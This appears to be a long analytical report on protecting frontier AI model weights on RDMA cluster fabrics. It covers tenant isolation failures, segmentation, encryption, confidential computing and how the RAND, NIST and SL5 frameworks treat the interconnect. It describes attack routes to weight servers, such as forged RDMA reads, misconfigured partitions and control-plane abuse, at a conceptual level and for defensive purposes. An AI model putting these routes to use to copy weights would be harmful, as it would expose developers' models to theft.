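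Hedgehog's *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* adds two details from those tests. On one fabric, one tenant could list 532 hostnames and endpoints. At another provider, servers belonged to both an isolated partition and the default partition, which broke the isolation. Hedgehog sells software that configures networks automatically, so it has an interest in stressing manual errors, but both examples are specific.

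Seeing a list of machines is much less serious than reading their memory. The list shows that the fabric's directory responds to queries it should reject, which would help an intruder find weight servers, but it doesn't prove that RDMA requests would reach them. The servers in two partitions are more worrying, because a forged request needs a shared partition to reach its target. Neither account gives the number of clusters with faulty keys, so the tests don't show how common the problem is.

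In the most serious result, Nanos and colleagues ran code on another tenant's machine, in a test between two tenants that they owned. Hedgehog traces this to flaws in shared Kubernetes software, which manages containers across a cluster. The attack had little to do with RDMA. Although the fabric was badly divided, ordinary software flaws were easier to exploit than RDMA.

NVIDIA said in June 2026 that customers underuse InfiniBand's security features because they understand Ethernet better. It also said that a minor error in tenant isolation could expose proprietary data. It now offers three ready-made profiles. "Bare Metal Cloud" separates tenants with partitions, and "Secured Bare Metal Cloud" adds management keys and rate limits. "General", meant for single-tenant clusters, has only a basic configuration.

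The profile is based on how many customers share the fabric, so a frontier developer with its own training cluster, as a single tenant, would fall under "General". Choosing that profile would be a mistake if the fabric also connects machines that shouldn't reach the weights, because it doesn't account for how valuable the data is or how far the developer trusts each of its own machines.

### Five kinds of cluster

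The same barrier gives very different protection depending on what the cluster is for.

| Setting | Who shares a segment with the weights | What an RDMA attack could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose training cluster | All servers in the job, and perhaps storage and data preparation | Shards on any server in the job |
| Cluster shared by research and training teams | The training job, plus other staff's experiments unless the operator separates them | An unreleased model, starting from a researcher's job |
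| Rented multi-tenant cluster | The customer's own servers, if the provider has configured it correctly | The customer's own servers, or another customer's after a mistake |
| Inference fleet | Anything from one copy of the model to the whole fleet | One copy, or many identical ones |
| Training across sites | Servers at every site | Shards at one site from a machine at another |

**A single-purpose training cluster** needs the largest segment. *CoreWeave*, a review of the cloud company by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, uses Meta's Llama 3 as an example. Its largest training job used about 16,000 GPUs at a time, or some 2,000 servers with eight GPUs each. The servers all hold part of the model and have to exchange data, so no partition can separate them completely without stopping the job.

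Segmentation can keep machines that don't hold weights, such as login servers and the ones that prepare training data, off the RDMA network used by the servers that do. This fairly simple division removes much of the danger, though it can't do much about an intruder on a server that holds weights.

**A cluster shared by research and training teams** is harder to segment because servers move between the two teams' jobs. According to the CoreWeave review, frontier labs run small, low-priority experiments on spare servers during a large training job. When one of the large job's servers fails, a spare replaces it. The Llama 3 job had 419 server failures in 54 days, nearly eight a day.

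If the spares stay in the training job's segment so that they can take over quickly, researchers' experiments on them run in the same segment as the weights. An intruder with one researcher's account would then have the user-level access from which ReDMArk's unauthorised read starts. The operator could instead move a spare into the segment only when the training job needs it, after stopping the experiment and wiping the server. This would take longer, and the operator would have to change the partition correctly several times a day.

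Slurm, a widely used job scheduler, also has "partitions", but these are queues of machines for different kinds of job. Two jobs in separate Slurm partitions can still share an InfiniBand partition, so Slurm's partitions can give a false sense of separation.

**A rented multi-tenant cluster** has the clearest boundary, because each customer's servers don't need to communicate with another's. CoreWeave gives each tenant its own InfiniBand partition. For its most security-conscious customers, it also won't use SHARP, which makes switches do some of a job's arithmetic, on a shared fabric. An attacker who rents a server in the cluster is therefore no better placed for an RDMA attack than one using a machine outside the building, unless the fabric is badly configured, in which case renting a server may be enough.

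Renting a whole data centre removes the risk from other customers but not from insiders. Nanos and colleagues point out that tenants "still hire and fire interns, consultants, partner companies, academic collaborators", and may want to keep these groups apart on the same hardware. A developer that does has the same problem as a shared research cluster, which the provider's partition between tenants does not solve.

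An inference fleet can have much smaller segments because separate copies of the model have little need to exchange data. theCUBE Research notes that some models generate heavy traffic among accelerators during inference, but that this traffic stays mostly among the servers handling the same requests.

In a fleet of 1,000 servers where each copy of the earlier one-terabyte model occupies two servers, an intruder on one server can send RDMA requests to the 999 others if the whole fleet is one segment. Giving each copy its own segment reduces that to one server, but that server holds the other half of the model. Each segment must contain at least one complete copy, so segmentation can't stop an intruder on a weight server from trying to get the rest of the model.

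Small segments do help against an intruder who starts elsewhere, such as on a server that runs tools for AI agents, provided the operator keeps that server out of the segments that hold the weights. They also reduce the number of copies from which a thief could collect missing shards. But new servers start more slowly, because they can't use a product like ModelExpress to copy weights from a running server in another segment. The operator would have to briefly open a path between the segments or load the weights from storage.

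**Training across sites** can extend a network segment beyond one building. NVIDIA recommends equipment such as Spectrum-XGS Ethernet for jobs that span data centres. If the sites' fabrics form one segment, an intruder at the less secure site can send requests to weight servers at the other. Someone who taps the line between the sites can also read the traffic, unless the operator encrypts it.

The operator can limit this by sending traffic between the sites through a few gateway machines, so that most servers at one site can't address those at the other. This works best for training methods in which the sites exchange updates only occasionally. If every server had to exchange data with distant ones at each step, the gateways would become a bottleneck.

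### Trust inside a segment

Partitions were not designed to protect a server from other machines in the same partition. That protection comes from remote keys, protection domains and connection numbers, which have all the weaknesses that ReDMArk and NeVerMore found.

Making a data-preparation server a limited member of the weight servers' partition would not isolate it, because it could still reach every weight server. The weight servers have to be full members to talk to one another, and a limited member can talk to every full member.

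A better arrangement uses two partitions. The weight servers and a storage server share one, while the storage server and the data-preparation machines share the other. The network blocks RDMA requests from a data-preparation machine to a weight server, so an intruder on a data-preparation machine would have to take over the storage server before reaching the weight servers. That is a real improvement, but it makes storage servers valuable targets, and DeepSeek's 3FS deployment had 180 storage servers.

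Some research systems restrict traffic more finely than segmentation does. In Bedrock, by Xing and colleagues, the switch passes only packets that belong to a registered connection, so being on the same segment as a server isn't enough to reach it. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) notes that Bedrock also checks, on the server, which program is using a connection. This would stop another program on the same machine from using that connection. Anyone with root on the server could presumably tamper with this second check, but the check in the switch would still work.

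A developer could apply the same idea more coarsely, for instance by letting a data-preparation server reach only the storage machines it writes to. Very fine rules are difficult for large training jobs, because thousands of servers open connections to one another and any failure changes which servers need to connect.

### Ways around a correct barrier

An intruder who can't send packets across a network boundary may be able to change which machines are inside it. In Oracle's system, the control plane adds a server's adapters to a customer's partition when it assigns the server to that customer's cluster. Anyone who can instruct the control plane to do this can put a server they control in the same partition as the weights. A stolen login for the customer's cloud account could be enough, without a break-in at Oracle, if the account has permission to add servers.

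If the account can manage servers but can't open the weights, adding a machine to the segment and using it for an RDMA attack could be one of the better routes left. An alert whenever a machine joins a segment that holds weights would be a simple precaution. But on a cluster that replaces eight servers a day, someone would have to tell suspicious additions from routine ones.

In a rented cluster, the provider's administrators may also be able to change the segmentation. Nanos and colleagues say that frontier labs generally rent bare metal and give the provider only read-only access to the labs' own systems. That protects the software on the servers but doesn't necessarily stop a provider that runs the subnet manager from changing which machines can reach them.

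The boundary also has to match on every network that reaches the same machines. *Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026), a paper from Netris, which sells network automation, discusses how to align Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink partitions and update them together. If an operator splits a 72-accelerator rack between two teams on InfiniBand but not on NVLink, one team's accelerators might still be able to reach the other's memory over NVLink. A late update could cause a similar problem when a server moves to a new team, because for a while the server would belong to the new team on one network and the old team on another.

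### Enclaves for machines that hold weights

The weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard are also a form of segmentation. An enclave contains only machines that need direct access to a protected model's weights, such as machines used for training, fine-tuning, inference or interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings). Less dangerous models stay outside. The enclave sits within a larger network that has no connection to the outside world.

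Thiergart and colleagues combine network segmentation with access controls and physical isolation, so a mistake in a partition table alone shouldn't let an outside machine in. They haven't settled how much physical separation an enclave needs, and list separate racks, rooms and buildings as possibilities. For RDMA, it matters most whether any fabric link crosses the enclave's boundary. The cap on outbound traffic rules out an ordinary high-speed link, so the fabric effectively has to end there.

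A server that prepares training data would sit outside the enclave, with no path for sending RDMA requests to a weight server. The draft also requires developers to test and sign all code before it runs in an enclave. If the signing process works, an attacker could no longer use a researcher's stolen account alone to start a hostile job beside the model, which would remove the user foothold as well as the neighbour foothold.

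Segmentation would burden the shared research cluster most. AI models would run their experiments outside the enclave, and human researchers couldn't run untested code on its spare servers. A developer would have to leave those servers idle, find approved work for them, or keep fewer spares and accept longer interruptions.

Training across sites would change even more, because the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites doing reinforcement learning could exchange gradients once a day on physical media. They ask for evidence on whether a long-distance link could ever be secured against a state attacker, which would help determine whether the restriction is necessary.

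Servers inside an enclave still trust one another. A training job with 2,000 servers would still need all of them on one fabric, so a compromised server could still send RDMA requests to the rest. The developer could reduce that risk by dividing the enclave further, with inference and interpretability work in separate partitions from training. An interpretability team may need only one copy of a finished model, and it doesn't need access to the servers training the next one.

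## What encryption and confidential computing add

Four kinds of attacker can still threaten the weights after an operator segments the fabric. An eavesdropper taps a cable or controls a switch. A forger controls a job or machine inside the segment and sends requests that appear to come from another machine. A compromised peer is a server under an intruder's control that has valid access to the weights. A compromised host is a weight server where an intruder, or a dishonest cloud provider, controls the operating system or virtualisation software underneath the program that runs the model.

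An operator can encrypt traffic on the fabric, authenticate each remote request, or block the host from accessing the accelerator's memory, and each of these protections stops different attackers.

| Attacker | Encrypting fabric traffic | Authenticating each request | Closing accelerator memory to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper | Stops | No effect | No effect on the fabric |
| Forger | Stops only if the encryption also authenticates | Stops impersonation | Stops reads of accelerator memory if it also shuts out the adapter |
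| Compromised peer | No effect | No effect | No effect on data the peer may receive |
| Compromised host | No effect | No effect | Stops direct reading |

A compromised peer gets past all three because it holds the right keys. The operator can only limit what each peer may read, for instance by registering the buffers that hold intermediate results but not the memory that holds the weights.

### Encrypting and authenticating RDMA requests

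Modern systems usually encrypt and authenticate in one step. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how a common method, AES-GCM, does this between a processor and a GPU. The sender encrypts each message using a shared secret key and a counter that goes up with each message, then attaches a tag computed from the key and the encrypted message. The receiver computes its own tag, using its own copy of the counter. If someone has altered the message or resent an old one, the tags don't match and decryption fails.

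An RDMA adapter that did the same would reject a remote machine's forged packets even if the attacker had guessed the connection and sequence numbers. It could also hide remote keys from anyone watching the cable. But it wouldn't by itself stop ReDMArk's unauthorised read, because the intruder uses their own connection and the tags would be valid. The server would also have to refuse the connection or restrict which memory each client can read.

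In NeVerMore, a local user could forge packets despite IPsec because IPsec protects the path between two machines rather than each connection separately. Giving each connection its own key should close that gap, provided the adapter that holds the keys is secure. An intruder who ran code on the adapter could probably use the keys too.

In 2020, Taranov and colleagues proposed sRDMA, an early design of this kind. It uses symmetric cryptography, in which both ends hold the same secret key, and runs it on the network adapters. The team built a version on programmable adapters.

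RoCE still has no built-in encryption, but in 2025 Heer and colleagues added AES encryption to BALBOA, their prototype RDMA adapter built on a reprogrammable chip. BALBOA runs at 100 gigabits per second, a quarter the speed of the 400-gigabit adapters described earlier. Its example encryption core uses ECB mode, which turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks and doesn't detect tampering. The prototype is evidence that an adapter can encrypt RDMA traffic as it passes, but a developer would need a stronger mode to protect weights.

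Commercial adapters now have some of the necessary hardware. Heer and colleagues note that NVIDIA's BlueField-3 has dedicated encryption circuits. NVIDIA says its DOCA software platform can provide end-to-end encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. If that figure holds for RDMA traffic between accelerators, it would be fast enough for a large AI cluster. No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it encrypts its training fabric, so it's unclear how much developers use these features there.

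Encryption can also make monitoring harder. If the operator encrypted memory addresses and operation types, Bedrock's switches couldn't log them, so the adapters would have to log them instead.

### How confidential computing shuts out the host

If the adapter does the encrypting, the weights are readable again once they reach the server. Confidential computing is meant to protect them there.

NVIDIA's confidential computing requires an Intel or AMD processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host can't read. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside that virtual machine, agree on a secret key and encrypt the data they send each other. The data passes through a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the host can see but that contains only encrypted data.

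Before sending any weights, the developer can ask for attestation, a signed report that identifies the hardware and the software it loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. A developer could similarly withhold the key to an encrypted checkpoint from any server that fails attestation.

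Confidential computing would close some of the easier routes to the weights. An intruder with full control of the host could no longer simply read accelerator memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the GPU also blocks the baseboard management controller from reaching a customer's data. But an intruder who breaks into the serving program is already inside the confidential virtual machine and can read whatever that program can. The same may be true of someone who uses the scheduler to run a job as an authorised user.

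Developers that rent bare metal would also have to change how they run their software, because the Intel and AMD features work through virtual machines.

### RDMA under confidential computing

On current accelerators, confidential computing doesn't work with GPUDirect RDMA, the feature that lets an adapter reach accelerator memory directly. NVIDIA called the two incompatible in its August 2025 release notes and listed the feature as unsupported in its *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025). Asad and Grunseid (June 2026) describe it as "blocked outright" on NVIDIA's B200. Data sent to a GPU in another server therefore has to go through both servers' processors.

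This limitation happens to block the RDMA attack that matters most for weights. The adapter can't reach accelerator memory, so even a forged read that passes all the adapter's checks can't fetch weights from there. The adapter can still reach any host memory that the virtual machine shares with outside devices. A scheme like LMSYS's, which keeps a copy of each shard in host memory for RDMA, would presumably have to put that copy in shared memory, where the host could read it unless the developer's software had encrypted it first.

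The detour is slow. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted path between a processor and one GPU, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit adapter can carry. Adding processor threads didn't help, because a single core handles the encryption for each GPU.

This may be tolerable for inference. At that speed, loading the earlier one-terabyte model onto a server's eight B200s, with an eighth on each, would take about 13 seconds, and the weights would rarely need to move afterward. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, so the slowdown for a large training job is unknown and could be much larger than any they measured.

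A standard called TDISP could remove the detour by bringing devices such as GPUs and network adapters inside the protected environment. If both the GPU and the adapter supported it, GPUDirect RDMA could work again. Asad and Grunseid say the necessary hardware and driver support had not yet shipped for the system they tested.

TDISP would make confidential training more practical, but it would also restore the adapter's access to accelerator memory, so remote keys and flaws in the adapter would matter again. Attestation could show that an adapter was running approved firmware, but not that the firmware was free of unknown bugs. TDISP protects only the connection between a device and its server, so the operator would still need to encrypt traffic on the fabric.

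### From one server to one rack

NVIDIA's confidential computing has protected more of the system with each hardware generation. Hopper can combine eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine but leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic, also for up to eight GPUs.

Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to offer confidential computing at rack scale. One rack could hold many copies of the example model, so an operator could serve the model without sending weights outside the protected domain.

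Training at the scale of Llama 3 would still send data between racks. That job's 16,000 GPUs would fill more than 220 of these racks, which NVIDIA connects with InfiniBand or its Spectrum-X Ethernet. Rack-scale protection therefore covers the NVLink network well but doesn't establish whether data is protected on the RDMA fabric. It's also unclear whether an adapter can move data directly between protected GPUs in different racks.

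### The cost in speed

The most detailed public measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, whose employer, Confidential.ai, presumably benefits from low figures. They ran each workload with and without protection on the same server with eight B200s.

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Well-configured inference on four or eight GPUs | 1.5% to 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs with short answers (256 tokens) | About 14% |
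| Inference on one GPU with unmodified software | 35% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers | 11% to 13% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

Part of the slowdown comes from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer under confidential computing. In one test, generating each token took 181 commands, and the protected system took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one. When the commands were grouped so that the processor could send them together, the protected system took only 1.04 times as long.

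The rest of the slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which software can't avoid. Training slows down more because its GPUs exchange more data. A 13% slowdown would stretch a 54-day training job to 61 days, not counting any delay between servers.

Other published figures for the slowdown vary widely. NVIDIA says protected inference can reach 98% of normal speed, while Jain and colleagues cite research that puts the added delay at roughly 10% to 20%. Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that much of the difference could come from software settings and the type of workload. Jain and colleagues also say most inference still runs without confidential computing. Tech Edition lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and Lambda among the clouds adopting NVIDIA's version, but their customers don't necessarily turn it on.

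### What stays unencrypted in GPU memory

Confidential computing controls access to the high-bandwidth memory in NVIDIA's large accelerators but does not encrypt the weights stored there. Jain and colleagues say that encrypting them would slow the GPU too much because it reads the weights on every pass through the model. Someone who physically probed the memory or got past the firmware's access controls could still recover them. CloakLM's scrambling is meant to make the recovered bytes harder to use.

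GPU memory can be encrypted. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, a smaller server card, encrypts data travelling to and from its external memory. But the largest accelerators use much faster memory, which would probably be harder to protect in the same way.

NVIDIA's protection covers basic physical attacks, such as recording traffic between the processor and GPU, as in *Hermes Attack*. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which a state might be able to carry out after getting someone into a data centre.

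Outsiders also have trouble checking how well the protection works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, cite proprietary components, undocumented functions and complex interactions between processor and GPU as obstacles. Asad and Grunseid measured only performance and assumed the protection was secure. A developer that relies on confidential computing against state attackers is therefore placing considerable trust in NVIDIA's design.

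### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues require two kinds of encryption in control SC-8(1) of their draft. Accelerators in a weight enclave must encrypt all data sent over "chip-to-chip interconnects (e.g., NVLink, UALink, custom fabrics)". Separately, data must be encrypted end to end. It must reach the accelerator already encrypted, and the accelerator must cut off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything and restore that access only after encrypting the data again. Under another control, SC-49, even a host with full privileges must not be able to override this separation.

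Current products do not meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell relies on the processor's protected environment to isolate memory and verify code, while the draft requires the accelerator to control its own memory.

They also warn about composition attacks, in which a compromised host gives the accelerator a series of operations that are individually approved but together leak data. A research design called Ascend-CC addresses both problems. It doesn't require trusting the host's processor, and the accelerator's firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order. Alternatively, a developer could allow only larger programs that it has checked for leaks, both individually and in combination.

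SC-8(1) doesn't mention RDMA, InfiniBand or RoCE. Its two named examples, NVLink and UALink, connect accelerators within a server or rack, and a separate part of the control covers traffic between facilities. Neither description clearly covers the RDMA fabric that connects servers inside one enclave. The phrase "custom fabrics" could include it, and the draft's overview refers more broadly to encrypting data that travels between accelerators during distributed work.

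The end-to-end requirement probably covers the fabric. If an accelerator encrypts weights before they reach anything the host can access, the network adapter will send only encrypted weights. But an auditor who looked only at the interconnect requirement could approve a cluster that encrypts NVLink traffic but not InfiniBand traffic. Adding InfiniBand and RoCE to the list of examples would prevent that mistake.

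## Why security frameworks for AI developers rarely name the interconnect

A developer would find little published guidance to check its fabric against. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights never mentions RDMA, InfiniBand or the interconnect. NIST's 2026 draft on AI data centres describes RDMA as a useful feature but doesn't list it as a threat. The draft SL5 standard goes further and names NVLink, but not the networks that carry RDMA.

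Security frameworks may omit the interconnect because specialists judged it a minor risk, or because nobody raised it. A developer relying on a framework could reasonably accept the specialists' judgment in the first case, but has to assess the risk itself in the second.

### How RAND built its list

RAND's researchers sorted attackers into five classes by resources and defined a security level to match each class.

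| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
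| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

They then listed 38 routes to the weights in nine categories, ranging from unauthorised code and stolen credentials to physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks and spies. Experts helped estimate how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route, on a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (over 80%). They generally placed a defence against a route in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that route.

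A route that isn't on the list has no score, so this procedure produces no defence against it. Experts also helped revise the levels, and they could have suggested a defence for the fabric directly.

The names of the 38 routes are weak evidence because they are broad and none mentions a particular network technology. The appendices are a better test because they give many specific cases. None of RAND's examples there concerns RDMA, although three concern hotel door locks. The closest examples are wiretaps, which could capture weights in transit, and a 2023 paper on information leaking between the parts of a multi-GPU system.

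RAND's detailed security measures come closer to naming the interconnect. RAND recommends that developers at SL4 use only hardware with audited source code, and it calls network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap". The network card checks each RDMA request, so this is probably the most relevant remark in the report, although RAND doesn't connect it with RDMA.

At SL5, RAND proposes keeping weights inside sealed devices that can run a model but can't output its weights. Its list of problems that still need research includes two questions about the interconnect: whether these devices should be able to copy weights to one another, and whether they should synchronize weights across GPUs during training.

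### What NIST's two documents cover

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, is a joint project of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was open for public comment until 25 September 2026.

Guo and Tomlinson say that high-speed networks with RDMA let thousands of accelerators work as one system. In their advice on choosing a network, they mention cost, fit with existing equipment and "performance isolation", which means preventing one tenant from slowing down another, but they don't mention keeping tenants from reading each other's memory.

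Four of their 14 entries on threats and challenges come close to the fabric:

- Attackers could exploit virtual network software to intercept training data or manipulate weights.
- Data could leak between tenants who share computers, storage and networks.
- Attackers could intercept traffic between data centres.
- Malicious firmware could survive in components that include network cards.

The firmware entry goes into detail only on management controllers and server boot software, so an operator who followed it up would learn almost nothing about adapters.

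Guo and Tomlinson's method may partly explain the omission. They set out to compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and to concentrate on the differences. RDMA came from supercomputers, so its dangers are easy to treat as old ones. But this doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because supercomputers also have management controllers, and Guo and Tomlinson give those their own subsection.

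Supercomputers have separate guidance in NIST's SP 800-234, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (draft, Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025; final version, Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). An overlay adds advice for one kind of system to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. This one adds advice to 60 controls, and the final version lists high-speed networks among the features that make supercomputers unusual.

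The 2025 draft has 288 controls in all. Several of those that matter for RDMA have extra guidance:

| Control | Subject | Extra guidance in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4 | Which flows of information to allow | For the whole system |
| SC-4 | Data left exposed in shared resources | For the computing zone, which contains the fabric |
| SC-8(1) | Encryption in transit | For the whole system |
| IA-3 | Identifying devices | None |
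| SC-7 | Protecting network boundaries | None |
| SC-39 | Keeping programs separate | None |

The last three controls still apply to a supercomputer, but they are worded generally, so the operator has to work out some of the details. To apply the control on identifying devices, for example, the operator would need to know that an InfiniBand adapter can report a false identity, as Oracle found.

### Developers' frameworks and the SL5 draft

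Some AI developers publish frameworks that tie the protection a model needs to how dangerous its abilities are. RAND cites two from 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. RAND reported in 2024 that such frameworks often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand, and that they did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

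That is enough to explain why those early frameworks would not discuss InfiniBand. A company that hasn't yet published its rules for storing weights is unlikely to have published rules for partition keys. Companies revise these documents, though, so RAND's description may not reflect what the current versions require.

The draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, is a partial exception. It turns RAND's highest security level into specific controls, one of which deals with traffic between accelerators, though it doesn't name InfiniBand or RoCE.

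The SL5 draft and the NIST overlay both cover encryption in transit under SC-8(1), which would be an obvious place to name the RDMA fabric.

### Do broader rules already cover the fabric?

The simplest defence of not naming the interconnect is that general rules already cover RDMA. The texts directly support this, since most of the problems in earlier sections fit one of RAND's 38 attack routes.

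| Problem on the fabric | Route on RAND's list |
|---|---|
| A server accepts a guessed or leaked remote key | Alternative, less secure ways of gaining access |
| An operator configures a partition wrongly | Incorrect configuration |
| A flaw lets a tenant run code on an adapter | Existing vulnerabilities in the machine-learning stack |
| An intruder taps a cable | Eavesdropping and wiretaps |
| A supplier delivers a switch with malicious firmware | Supply-chain attacks on equipment |

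The first row is a particularly good match. RAND warns that systems often have a second way in that their owners neglect because it isn't the main one, such as an old remote-login service or an administration console without a password. RDMA is a second way into a server's memory that bypasses the operating system's usual checks.

Some of RAND's measures would be demanding if a developer applied them literally to the fabric. SL2 requires that "plaintext weights are not transported over public or unencrypted channels". A cluster that sends new weights from training servers to inference servers over unencrypted RoCE would break that rule.

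RAND probably didn't intend this. Its experts largely agreed on the SL2 measures, and many thought that plenty of organisations had already implemented much of the lower levels. They would have been less likely to think so if SL2 required encryption on every training fabric. The SL1 version of the rule covers only "untrusted" networks, and many readers may assume that SL2 has the same limit.

At SL3, copying a full set of weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND gives duplicating a production model as an example. Software such as ModelExpress makes such copies automatically whenever a new server starts. The approval can cover a set number of copies, so it could include these, but only if someone realises that starting a server counts as copying the model.

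SL3 also requires 802.1X, which has no InfiniBand equivalent. An assessor of an InfiniBand cluster would have to decide whether the rule applies to the fabric and, if so, what could replace 802.1X.

More broadly, Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust", an approach that treats every request as a possible threat and continuously authenticates users, devices and programs. Ordinary RDMA does not work that way, because its packets don't identify the sender's connection. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend monitoring how programs on different machines communicate, which could include looking for unexpected remote reads.

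General rules cover the fabric, but they seem relevant only to readers who recognise a remote key as a credential and the fabric as an unencrypted channel.

### Why RAND has no entry for RDMA

One possible reason is that frameworks describe attackers and results, and leave the choice of technology to the developer. That fits the companies' early frameworks well, but not RAND's appendices, which are detailed enough to specify the randomness of passwords and suggest filling USB ports with epoxy, and so could have mentioned the interconnect too.

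RAND's rule for admitting a route may have made more difference. A route could get onto the list in any of three ways:

- The researchers found evidence that someone had used it successfully in a real attack.
- Most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.
- Several experts said it had happened, even though the evidence wasn't public.

There was no public case of theft through RDMA, so a framework could not include it on the basis of a known incident. ReDMArk and NeVerMore had already been published, but they demonstrated attacks only in the laboratory. Including RDMA would have required support from the experts.

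But the rule wasn't very strict. RAND included model extraction, in which an attacker works out the weights from a model's answers, although the experts' views of it ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. In a few cases without direct evidence, RAND accepted similar attacks as a guide. RDMA attacks could probably have qualified if enough experts had argued for them.

RAND also gave its interviewees a chance to bring up the fabric by asking about routes that were especially relevant to training, research or production, and about important ones that AI companies underrated. RAND doesn't list the suggestions it turned down, so it's impossible to tell whether anyone mentioned the fabric. It is therefore a guess that RAND's rule for admitting routes kept RDMA out, although the rule itself is documented.

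The choice of experts offers another clue. The 32 people were:

- six government specialists in information security
- six from the security industry
- eight security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies
- four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies
- two specialists in insider threats

RAND doesn't describe any of them as a specialist in cluster networks. Some of the 14 company employees may have known the subject well, but RAND didn't choose them for that.

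Few people seem to study the security of these networks. The same two researchers, Taranov and Rothenberger, worked on three of the main studies, ReDMArk, NeVerMore and sRDMA. Oracle struggled to find practical guidance on InfiniBand, and says it started with RoCE partly because Ethernet has a larger body of security practice and tools. This evidence is circumstantial, and no document in this group gives a shortage of specialists as a reason for leaving the fabric out.

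If NIST's supercomputer overlay gives the fabric less attention than other risks, inexperience is also unlikely to be the reason. The 17 people who wrote it include staff from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Argonne and Sandia national laboratories, which have run very large computing clusters for years.

### One trusted owner

Someone who assumes that everyone on a fabric works for the same owner has less reason to worry about one machine reading another's memory. The draft overlay by Guo and colleagues is direct evidence of this assumption. They wrote it mainly for systems without multiple tenants, and they note that a supercomputer with several tenants may need a separate overlay.

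RAND doesn't state the assumption, but some of its measures have the same effect. For example, SL3's rule about dedicated machines would still allow a low-trust machine elsewhere on the same fabric.

At SL4, RAND puts the weights inside a protected area and limits the data that can leave it. That area can be a single server or an entire data centre. If a developer chooses the data centre, a machine that prepares training data could read a weight server's memory without any data leaving the protected area.

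The assumption doesn't explain why Guo and Tomlinson don't name RDMA in their draft, which has an entry on the dangers of sharing a data centre. They describe a "trust dilemma" in which users, model owners and operators each need protection from the others. They recognised that tenants might attack one another, so they could easily have named RDMA as a means of attack, as Oracle does.

### Secrecy

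Developers may also have good fabric security and choose not to describe it publicly. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly share everything they know about their defences, and at SL4 it recommends keeping significant parts of the system that protects the weights secret. For example, a published description of which machines can reach a weight server would help a thief.

Secrecy about defences could explain why a company's own framework omits the interconnect, though there is no direct evidence that it does. It explains little about the same omission by RAND and NIST, because neither was describing the defences of a particular cluster. A general recommendation to restrict remote reads would reveal nothing new to attackers, since ReDMArk's findings have been public since 2021.

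Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from telling whether a company has secured RDMA thoroughly or never considered it, since its published framework could be the same in either case. Oracle has a commercial reason to describe its protections, because it wants customers to trust its clusters, but a developer that guards only its own models has no such reason.

### Is leaving it out a reasonable choice?

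There is a good case for leaving the interconnect off a general list of security requirements. RAND warns that a framework with too many fixed requirements can distract an organisation from its own needs. It usually advises developers to finish one level before investing in the next, and at SL2 it prioritises the most common attacks. By that reasoning, developers can secure the interconnect after they have closed the easier attack routes.

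Rules that name specific interconnects also go out of date quickly. A rule about InfiniBand would not cover Amazon's and Google's own RDMA variants, and a rule that listed every current product would need constant revision. A broad rule about access to weights would still apply after the technology changed.

The argument against leaving the interconnect unnamed is that people often check only what is written down. At SL2, RAND says that network traffic should be encrypted by default, and its examples cover remote logins, websites, Wi-Fi, shared files and staff directories. An auditor who checked only those examples could approve a cluster whose interconnect, its busiest network, was unencrypted.

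RAND says its levels are not a standard, so it would be unfair to blame RAND if an auditor used them as one. But auditors have few alternatives. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centres lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices. RAND also says that flexible frameworks can leave organisations with "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires.

Testing may miss the interconnect too. At SL4, developers plant software in the protected area, where it tries to copy itself and contact the internet. This tests the outer boundary, but not whether one machine inside can read another's memory. The expert attack teams that RAND recommends from SL3 would have design documents, code and employee logins, so they could test the interconnect, but someone on the team would need to know enough about RDMA to try.

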